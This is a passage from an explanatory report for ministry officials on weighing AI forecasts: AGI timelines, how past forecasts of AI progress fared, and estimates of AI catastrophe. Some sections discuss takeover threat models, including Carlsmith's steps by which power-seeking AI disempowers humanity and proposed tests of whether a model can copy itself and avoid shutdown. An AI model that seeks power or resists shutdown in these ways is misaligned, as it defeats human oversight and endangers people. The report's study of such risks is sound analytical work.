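| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (April–May) | AI beats the top tenth of experts in 90% of non-physical work at up to five times the human cost | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
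| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (April–May) | The same | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The last two rows assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel's median chance of that was 80%, and half of it falls before 2050, which implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Without the condition, the panel's median date would be later.

The officials should choose one event and one date that matter to their decision, rather than average the five dates, which would give a year in the 2030s that doesn't correspond to any particular event. They can then work out what each source implies about their choice. Suppose they choose AGI by the end of 2032. None of the sources forecasts exactly this, so the officials have to infer a probability from each. They might read the Metaculus forecast as 50%, the AI Futures view as 60% (since AGI could follow automated programming fairly soon) and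 the panel's as 15%. The last two are guesses, and the officials should label them as such.

The average is 42%. Leaving out each source in turn shows how much it depends on any one of them.

| Sources | Average |
|---|---|
| All | 42% |
| Without the panel | 55% |
| Without Metaculus | 38% |
| Without the AI Futures Project | 33% |

The officials should report this as "between a third and just over a half". The AI Futures model is built on METR's trend, and many Metaculus forecasters have probably studied the same chart, so the two forecasts are not independent. If the officials count them as one and give the panel equal weight, the average is 35%.

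This range may be precise enough, depending on the decision. A programme that is worthwhile whenever the chance is above 20% is justified at every figure in the table, but a power that requires a chance above 50% is justified only if the panel's forecast is excluded. That result depends on the officials' guess that the panel would give a probability of 15% by 2032, so they should ask the panel for its actual figure before the minister decides on the power.

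## How past forecasts of AI turned out

The officials' estimate of "between a third and just over a half" weights each source equally. They could improve it if they knew that one source usually errs in the same direction. People have published dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and since about 2021 researchers have also collected probabilities on narrower questions and scored them. Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests, and have often expected it to change workplaces and roads too soon.

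### Dates for human-level AI since 1950

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed 95 predictions of when machines would match human thinking. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, which gives little support to the joke that people expect AI just in time to save them from dying. They found some truth in another joke, that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed had put AI at similar distances.

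Armstrong and Sotala misread a spreadsheet column when they concluded that experts predicted no differently from anyone else. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the column they thought identified experts recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction. The inventor Ray Kurzweil appeared among both the experts and the non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong sorted the data again by occupation. People working specifically on AGI put it 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions, futurists in 47%, other AI researchers in 27% and everyone else in 13%. So an official who asks only AGI researchers will tend to hear an earlier date.

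The fifteen failures do not show that such predictions usually come too early, because by 2012 only predictions for dates that had already passed, such as 1980, could have failed. It was too soon to disprove a prediction of AI by 2080. Some early forecasters did expect a long wait. In a 1973 survey of experts described by MIRI, an AI research institute, the most common answer for human-level machines was "More than 50 years", and those respondents were right.

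### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021, the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt offered prizes for forecasts of the best scores on four AI tests in June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a website that pays people for accurate probabilities. Steinhardt (2022) reports the first results in *AI Forecasting One Year In*.

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
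|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

On the day the MATH forecasts came due, Minerva's developers published the new model's score of 50.3%. The previous record was about 7%, so a day earlier the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But the same forecasters had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, so they would soon have been badly wrong anyway.

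Careless forecasting does not explain the miss either. Hypermind's website limited how wide a range people could enter, which may have hurt the MMLU forecast. But Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 for a MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record that faced no such limit. Minerva's 2022 score on MATH was near the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

The forecasters who learned from this did better. Steinhardt made his own forecasts in July 2022 and graded them in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023). The MATH record rose to 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. Metaculus did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters again missed MMLU by a wide margin, even though they forecast a month later. Steinhardt was grading his own work on two questions, but he had written down his reasoning in advance, listing the possible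 sources of improvement, such as larger models, and estimating how much each would add. Most of these improvements happened, but he had forgotten that developers would also train the models on more data.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest test so far began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute put 172 questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate to 169 superforecasters and specialists. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament ran from June to October. Participants forecast alone, then in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasoning. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the tournament rewarded both accuracy and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Nobody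 could score questions about the distant future in time, so for those, participants predicted what the other participants would say.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored the 38 questions that had come due by 2025. The table shows the probabilities each group had given to the AI outcomes that occurred.

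| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The experts may have been closer for a reason that has little to do with expertise. The newsletter *Predictions* pointed out in 2023 that 42% of them had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which many people expect powerful AI soon.

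The same participants were too optimistic about green technology, so they did not underestimate every new technology. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million.

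Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. But the typical individual in either group did not beat either of two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the present trend will continue". Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy considerably, though not enough to beat the trend rule. The choice of questions favored the rules somewhat, since many concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

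### The expert panel and the Millennium Prize Problems

The institute's continuing panel, LEAP, has been collecting forecasts since 2025, and few of them can be checked yet. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a model almost immediately reached the score its experts had forecast for 2030. The institute takes recent benchmark results as a sign that its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous mathematics problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. The mathematician Alain Connes called them "totally inaccessible to computers" at the time, according to The Week's *Proof*. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert on its panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. If the chance were the same every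 year, that would be about 6% a year. This is close to the 5% chance that top human and AI forecasters gave in mid-2026 to AI solving one before the year ended, according to Astral Codex Ten.

AI companies and researchers have since claimed several results on these problems. Before the officials count these results as forecasting failures, they need to know who has checked them. The usual check is to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. The computer confirms that the proof establishes the statement as written in Lean, and people then have to confirm that this statement matches the original problem.

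| Claim in 2026 | What checkers have found |
|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, fluid flow (OpenAI, September) | The Lean proof runs, but it does not match the written paper |
| Yang–Mills, existence half (OpenAI, October) | Five physicists convened by OpenAI have accepted it |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Specialists in computer-checked mathematics have certified it |
| A further Navier–Stokes result (November) | Nobody outside the team has checked it |

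OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had shown that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, and included a Lean proof. A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof differs from the paper. Hansen thinks the code still solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge say OpenAI's proof used their unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) accepted the result in its headline and noted the controversy in the text below.

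The Yang–Mills claim covers half of a problem about whether a theory that physicists use every day has sound mathematical foundations. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee published the Lean code, about a million lines, but not the 1,147-page written proof, which its members do not claim to fully understand. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, guesses that the other half is "pretty far off". Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* describes the two November claims, which came from researchers who said AI had helped them.

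The officials can therefore treat the LEAP event as having very probably happened. Even if Buckmaster and Alpöge are right about the credit, their work also used an OpenAI model, so AI would still have helped substantially. The outcome of the 5% forecast is less clear, because that forecast was about AI solving the problem itself. The officials should mark it as probably wrong and leave the other claims out until more people outside the teams have examined them. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem where nobody could predict when it would be solved, because the solution depended on an insight rather than on steady work. The forecasters' low figures were reasonable on that view. The view needs revising if a computer can now search for such insights in bulk (OpenAI used 10,000 agents for 88 hours).

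### People who expected rapid progress

In a 2025 survey of 421 participants, half the respondents expected human-level machines by 2030. Epoch AI reports the participants' median forecasts for the end of 2025.

| Question | Start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
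| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The survey participants were nearly right on two tests, too low on two and too high on one. An early release of results from OpenAI's o3 model raised several starting scores while the survey was open, which helped those who answered late. The outdated starting figure for revenue does not fully explain the error in that forecast, because tripling the correct figure, $6.4 billion, would still have given only $19.2 billion. Participants who expected human-level machines before 2030 were no more accurate than the others, so accuracy in forecasting next year's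 test results is weak evidence that someone's date for AGI is right.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who built the biological-anchors model, published ten predictions about AI. For each of five kinds of task, she named one she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing within the year and a harder one she gave a 20% chance. She assessed the predictions that August in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). AI systems had achieved a perfect score at the year's mathematics olympiad and had finished a Pokémon game. They were far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests, and she could not tell whether one could organise a child's birthday party. Overall, she judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. She had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which she points out are also the easiest for AI.

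### Forecasts that ran too fast

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over the programming at a leading company in March 2027 and becomes far more intelligent than people by the end of that year. The scenario was one plausible course of events, and its writers' own median dates were later. In early 2026 they graded the part about 2025. They divided the actual change in each quantity by the change in the scenario, and the average was about 65%, equivalent to a test score rising by 13 points instead of 20. They later put the pace nearer 75%. One miss was the score on SWE-bench Verified, which reached 85% by the middle of 2025 in the scenario but was 80.9% at the end of the year in reality.

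Dividing the predicted time by the relative pace gives an adjusted date. The predicted time, from April 2025 to March 2027, is 23 months. At 65% of the predicted pace, the same progress takes 35 months and ends in March 2028, and at 75% it takes 31 months and ends in November 2027. This assumes that the pace stays the same, although the scenario itself depends on AI research speeding up.

The sharpest outside criticism was about that speeding-up. In June 2025 a critic who writes as titotal objected that the model behind the scenario gave a lot of weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. Such a curve reaches infinity on nearly the same date whatever the starting horizon. If the first doubling takes four months, starting from a one-minute horizon instead of a 16-hour one delays the working-year horizon by only about a year, compared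 with more than three years if every doubling took four months. The model's early dates therefore came largely from an assumption about the shape of the curve, which the data at the time could not confirm. The AI Futures Project accepted some of the criticism and has since replaced the model. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent groups routinely test influential models like this one.

Older forecasts about jobs and products missed by more. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. Ten years later, hospitals use AI to read scans and still hire radiologists. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and meant only the reading of images. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, and someone has to take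 responsibility for the diagnosis.

Driverless cars arrived later than predicted. Ford said in 2016 that it would sell cars without steering wheels to taxi services by 2021, and in 2019 Elon Musk predicted a million Tesla robotaxis by the end of 2020. Neither happened. Waymo's cars now carry paying passengers without a driver, but only in some cities.

Forecasters erred in both directions on a single set of questions that Metaculus ran from 2019 for the funder Open Philanthropy. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* found that forecasters had underestimated test scores and overestimated both the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, although chance could account for that. These forecasts were much less accurate than Metaculus's usual ones, and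 about 30% did no better than spreading probability evenly over every possible answer.

Metaculus's date for "weakly general AI" also moved later between 2025 and July 2026, to August 2028, even though models were improving quickly. This may be partly because of the question's wording. One of the required tests copies a chatbot contest that stopped running after 2019, so a model might be able to pass but have nobody to test it. Over a longer period, Metaculus's dates for general AI have moved closer, from about 50 years away to about five by 2025, as Sarma and colleagues note.

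### Why forecasters underestimated test scores

Some of the experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten think forecasters just had a single run of bad luck between 2022 and 2026. Events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, and AI abilities rise together, so one unexpected jump could make many forecasts wrong at once.

How unlucky the superforecasters would have to be depends on how closely the four AI outcomes were linked. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities in the tournament would multiply to about 1 in 32,000. If the outcomes were completely linked, the chance of all four would equal that of the least likely one, 2.3%, or about 1 in 43, which is unlucky but hardly absurd. The experts' probabilities give about 1 in 12 if the outcomes were completely linked.

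Suppose an official began by giving a 20% chance that the superforecasters' methods are biased against rapid AI progress, and suppose such a bias would produce results like these half the time. Even if the outcomes were completely linked, she should now put the chance of bias at

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.023) = 84%

Using the experts' 8.6% instead of 2.3% gives 59%. Later evidence also counts against luck as the explanation. The people who gave 5% to a Millennium Problem in mid-2026 had years of earlier surprises to learn from. And participants in the 2025 survey came fairly close on the tests, when they should have missed too if that year's progress had been an unforeseeable jump.

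Other experts suspect that good forecasters start from base rates that are too slow for AI. The results fit this view, since superforecasters, who rely most on base rates, did worse on AI than specialists, and people who already believed in rapid progress did better still. Extending trends would not always have worked either, because the MATH record had hardly moved before it jumped from 7% to 50%. Steinhardt's habit of listing what developers could still improve seems a better guide in such cases.

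A third view, that the tests make AI look more useful than it is, could explain only some of the forecasting errors. It holds that models learn to do well on short, tidy problems that a computer can mark, unlike the problems in radiology or wedding planning. That helps explain why forecasts overestimated how quickly AI would be used and underestimated how quickly its scores would rise. But it cannot explain the errors about scores, because the forecasters were asked to predict the scores themselves. The revenue figures are also evidence against it, since customers paid almost twice as much for AI as the forecasters expected.

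The most likely reason forecasters missed the scores is that they systematically underestimate progress, though one unusually lucky period for AI developers may have made this bias look larger than it is. The third view is mainly useful for limiting what the officials may conclude from a high score.

### Adjusting a forecast made today

Each view implies a different correction. If progress is faster than forecast by the 30 to 50% that Cotra found, something forecast to happen in 36 months would happen in about 24 to 28 months (36 divided by 1.5 and by 1.3).

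| If the cause was | A test score due in 36 months | A change in jobs or services due in 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Bad luck | 36 months | 36 months |
| Base rates that are too slow for AI | 24–28 months | 24–28 months |
| Tests that overstate usefulness | 24–28 months | 36 months or more |

An official who cannot choose between the rows can average them, which gives about 29 months for the score and 33 months for the change in jobs. The ministry would then plan model testing around the earlier date and retraining schemes around the later one.

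She should make this correction only for forecasters who have underestimated the pace of progress and have not already adjusted for it. The AI Futures Project's scenario predicted faster progress than occurred, so its dates should be moved later, unless they come from an update that already accounts for the error. Correcting each source for its record would bring the panel's and the AI Futures Project's forecasts closer together and narrow the range in the ministry's estimate.

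The correction is much less reliable for distant dates. Applied to the LEAP experts' median of 2050, it would bring AGI forward to between 2042 and 2044. But it comes from forecasts made seven months ahead, and nobody knows whether errors grow in proportion over 24 years. Choosing the forecasters with the best records does not solve this. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no link between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their views about risks later in the century. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the experts gave it 9%.

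## Using probabilities of catastrophe that cannot be checked

Forecasts of AGI can eventually be checked, but nobody can score a forecast of human extinction. If extinction happens, no one will be left to score it, and if it doesn't, a forecaster who said 10% may still have been right. The minister wants her emergency powers partly to prevent a disaster on that scale, so the officials need some idea of how likely one is, but the published estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

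### The published estimates

In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. A quarter of the AI experts gave at least 12%, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the medians for extinction from any cause were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts, so both groups seem to have thought that AI made up a large part of the risk.

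People who work on AI sometimes give much higher estimates. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he thought AI had a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within a decade. Harford reports this in a *Financial Times* column and also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

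The newest estimates come from AI models. In *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which collects forecasts from four leading models made by OpenAI and Anthropic. Each week, every model does its own web research before submitting its probabilities, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The table compares AIRO's median forecasts with those of the institute's human panel and the other estimates above.

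| Source | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters (2022) | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts (2022) | The same | 3% |
| Expert panel (May–June 2026) | AI causes the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050 | 2% |
| | The same by 2100 | 5% |
| AIRO (September 2026) | AI causes the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050 | 6% |
| | The same by 2100 | 12.3% |
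| Hubinger (September 2026) | AI kills everyone within ten years | Over 10% |

AIRO's estimates agree with the human estimates to within a factor of about three, but this only weakly confirms the human estimates, because a model that searches the web can find what people have already said. The four models also disagreed with one another, giving between 1.5% and 7.5% for 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* also raises the worry that whatever made AI forecasters wrong about the pace of AI may affect their other judgments about it.

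Before comparing two estimates, the officials have to check what each one counts as a catastrophe. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. That looks far more alarming than the table, but IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains that the experts could count a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy as catastrophic. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion, while the death of a tenth of humanity would mean more than 800 million deaths.

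Expectations about the pace of AI explain some of the remaining difference. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if AI is still just a capable assistant in 2030, and at 5% if it can match the best humans at mental and physical work by then. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of the chance of extinction when they assumed that AGI or transformative AI would arrive by 2070. An official who thinks these groups expect too little progress should therefore adjust the groups' estimates of the danger upward.

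### What eight weeks of argument changed

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to find out why informed people disagree so much. In spring 2023 the institute brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. They read, debated and made forecasts for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried expert spent 31.

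| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

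(An existential catastrophe is, roughly, extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.)

The concerned group moved by five points, though many participants said the arguments had not caused their changes. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the stalemate. The two sides mostly agree about whether powerful AI is coming this century, but they disagree about how quickly it would take control of events, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

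Their starting points also differed. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

The institute chose people who disagreed strongly, so the 0.12% and 20% do not show what experts in general believe. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, helped recommend the concerned group. Such stalemates also occur outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that when researchers in other collaborations were asked whether they or their opponents had changed their minds, about 34% said yes, 24% said no and the rest said it was complicated.

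Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two sides together. One of the best they found would close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap on average. The ministry should not expect the experts to agree by 2030, but it can collect the evidence that both sides said they would take seriously. Among the most useful would be tests by METR or a similar group of whether an AI model can copy itself and avoid being shut down. The forty engineers could run that kind of test.

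### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should disregard all these estimates. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with comparable past cases, a reliable theory or a record of good judgment, and that forecasters of AI extinction have none of these. They republished the essay in October 2026, as talk of AI extinction spread.

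Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroid impacts happen from the thousands of small ones they have recorded, and physicists can calculate how big an asteroid would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Nobody can estimate the risk from AI this way, because we can learn little from past animal extinctions and the industrial revolution about whether people could control a superintelligent machine.

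Good judgment is hard to prove because rare events hardly affect a forecaster's score. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the two forecast events of all probabilities, their Brier scores would reliably show which was better only after on the order of a trillion forecasts.

Most of those trillion forecasts are wasted, though, because the two forecasters differ only on events with a chance below 1%, and a test can concentrate on those. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance, and another gives each one in a million. If none of the events happens, the first forecaster gave that outcome only a 5% chance (0.99^300), while the second considered it almost certain. Finding 300 unrelated events involving AI would be hard, and someone who passed the test could still be wrong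 about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has validated these estimates, but they overstate how hard it would be to learn anything about the people who make them.

They also think the estimates are probably too high, because people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to study it. They leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low, arguing that people who want restrictions should bear the burden of proof. That may be a fair rule for a debate about restrictions, but an official who wants the best estimate has to correct errors in both directions. They also prefer the superforecasters' figures to the experts'. But Todd found that superforecasters have since underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did, so it is no longer clear that their judgment on AI is better.

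The usual reply is that a government cannot avoid having an estimate. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute argues that people who debate AI policy already assume some level of risk but rarely state it (80,000 Hours, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* makes the same point about decisions in general.

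A break-even calculation shows what a decision assumes. Suppose a catastrophe would cost the country 10 trillion, and the emergency powers would cost 20 billion in lost investment and cut the chance of catastrophe by a tenth. They are worth their cost if

p × 0.1 × 10 trillion > 20 billion

which means a p above 2%. A minister who rejects the powers because they cost too much is acting as if the chance were lower than that, even if she has never named a figure.

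This reply works against anyone who thinks that refusing to give a number keeps the decision neutral, but it doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about legitimacy. A government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and a stranger's hunch is not such a reason, even when it is stated as a precise number. The minister may also reject the powers because they would be open to abuse, which implies nothing about p. The officials should use the estimates to see what a decision depends on, but defend it in public on other grounds.

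People disagree about how alarming a given probability is. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use the term only for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

### Forecasting smaller disasters

A more promising reply is that people can forecast smaller harms and check the results. Harford makes this point about AIRO, which also covers much smaller losses of life and money. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also forecast a smaller harm, a single AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Those who expect such an event see an even chance of it happening by 2035, so some of the evidence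 may arrive within ten years.

Forecasters can also be tested on the conditions they attach to a risk. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity estimated the yearly chance that people would cause an epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The median was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The median respondent did not expect models to pass that test until after 2030. The researchers then ran the test and found that models could already pass it. The specialists' estimate fell back to 0.4% if the models had safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders was compulsory.

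The test shows that respondents underestimated the models, but it does not show that the yearly risk of catastrophe is 1.5%. A decade without a catastrophe would not settle that either, because such a decade has an 86% chance of happening if the yearly risk is 1.5% and a 97% chance if it is 0.3%. The officials need forecasts of harms common enough to happen several times in a few years, such as AI-assisted break-ins to company networks.

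Even a good record on small harms would not fully support estimates of large ones. Large asteroids obey the same physics as small ones, but a machine that takes over a country differs in more than scale from one that crashes a payment system. Small accidents might also lead companies to install safeguards that prevent large ones, so more accidents now could mean less danger later. The reply works best for cyberattacks and epidemics, where a large disaster resembles a small one, and worst for loss of control over AI.

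Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments take measures that would help even if the risk were negligible. A reader of their essay objected that measures should also help if the risk is high, and that uncertainty about the estimates makes it hard to claim, as they do, that restricting AI would probably increase the danger. That objection is fair. The forty engineers would help whether the risk is negligible or high, because they would find ordinary security faults as well as catastrophic ones.

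### Multiplying the steps

Some researchers replace a hunch with an argument whose steps others can examine. The best-known example, Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), divides one route to disaster by 2070 into six steps and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts strategically with advanced skills | 65% |
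| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power in harmful ways | 65% |
| They take power from nearly all of humanity for good | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | About 5% |

The result is sensitive to small changes in the probability assigned to each step. Six steps at 80% each multiply to 26%, and six at 65% multiply to 7.5%, so lowering every step by 15 percentage points reduces the estimate to less than a third of what it was.

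Eliezer Yudkowsky and others argue that this method biases the answer low. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Giving him an even chance at each stage put his overall chance at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. One surprise does not refute a 2% forecast, but the stages were closely linked, because whatever got him through the early ones was likely to help with the later ones.

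Overlooking links of this kind can change the answer a great deal. Suppose an official thinks AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard to control, each of six steps has a 90% chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 40% chance. Each step considered alone has a 65% chance, and multiplying the six chances gives 7.5%. The correct answer is (0.9⁶ + 0.4⁶) / 2, or 27%. If the first five steps happen, AI is almost certainly hard to control, so the sixth has an 89% chance.

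The choice of which outcome to divide into steps matters even more. According to a commenter on the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group thought that many things had to go right for humanity to survive. If survival takes six steps at 80% each, its chance is 26% and the chance of disaster is 74%. The sceptics could make disaster look unlikely by dividing it into steps instead. Officials should do the calculation both ways and treat a large difference as a sign that the result depends mostly on the list of steps.

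Carlsmith tried to avoid the bias by stating each probability conditionally and by using versions with fewer steps. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%. His list is still useful because it shows where people disagree. If a critic gives the third step 5% instead of 40%, the ministry's testers can investigate that disagreement.

### Allowing for a wrong model

A calculation can also be wrong because it rests on a false assumption, which checking the arithmetic would not reveal. In 1954, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to yield about six megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion.

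Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explain how to allow for such mistakes in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). If a model gives a risk of p, has a chance e of being wrong, and the risk is q if it is wrong, the total is

(1 − e) × p + e × q

Suppose an AI company calculates that its new model has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If there is a 5% chance that the calculation is flawed, and the risk in that case is 10%, the total risk is (95% × 0.1%) + (5% × 10%), or about 0.6%. Most of that comes from the possibility of a flaw, so halving the original 0.1% would only lower the total to about 0.55%. Officials should spend their time looking for flaws in the calculation.

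Narayanan and Kapoor object that no model can supply e or q, so anyone who makes this correction has to guess them. They are right, and the guess greatly affects the result. If the risk given a flaw is 1% instead of 10%, the total falls from 0.6% to about 0.15%. But leaving out the correction amounts to guessing that e is zero, which is the least plausible value.

Allowing for the chance that an argument is wrong can also lower an estimate. If an argument gives a 20% risk, but there is a 30% chance that it is wrong and the risk is really 1%, the estimate should be about 14%. This adjustment rarely changes the order of magnitude of estimates of 1% or more, and it matters most when someone claims that a risk is tiny.

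### Ranges instead of single numbers

The officials could also use an imprecise probability instead of a single figure. This is a range, such as 1% to 6%, within which the evidence does not favour one value over another.

A single probability can hide how much evidence supports it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Lohn divides a total of one among the evidence for an event, the evidence against it and ignorance. He imagines a die with three hidden sides and three visible ones, one of which has a star. One-sixth of the total is then evidence for rolling a star, two-sixths is evidence against it and three-sixths is ignorance. The chance of rolling a star is therefore between one in six and four in six.

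An expert who gives a 25% chance of doom might have strong evidence, with shares of 0.25 for doom, 0.75 against it and 0 left to ignorance. She might also have almost no evidence, with shares of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, which imply the same 25%. Lohn recommends also asking experts how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against it. The shares are still an expert's judgment, so they don't make the estimate any easier to check, but the minister can use them to judge whether more research could change it.

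The next table applies a 1% to 6% probability of catastrophe to three measures, again assuming that a catastrophe would cost 10 trillion. The officials guessed how much each measure would reduce the risk.

| Measure | Cost | Cut in the chance of catastrophe | Net benefit at 1% | Net benefit at 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
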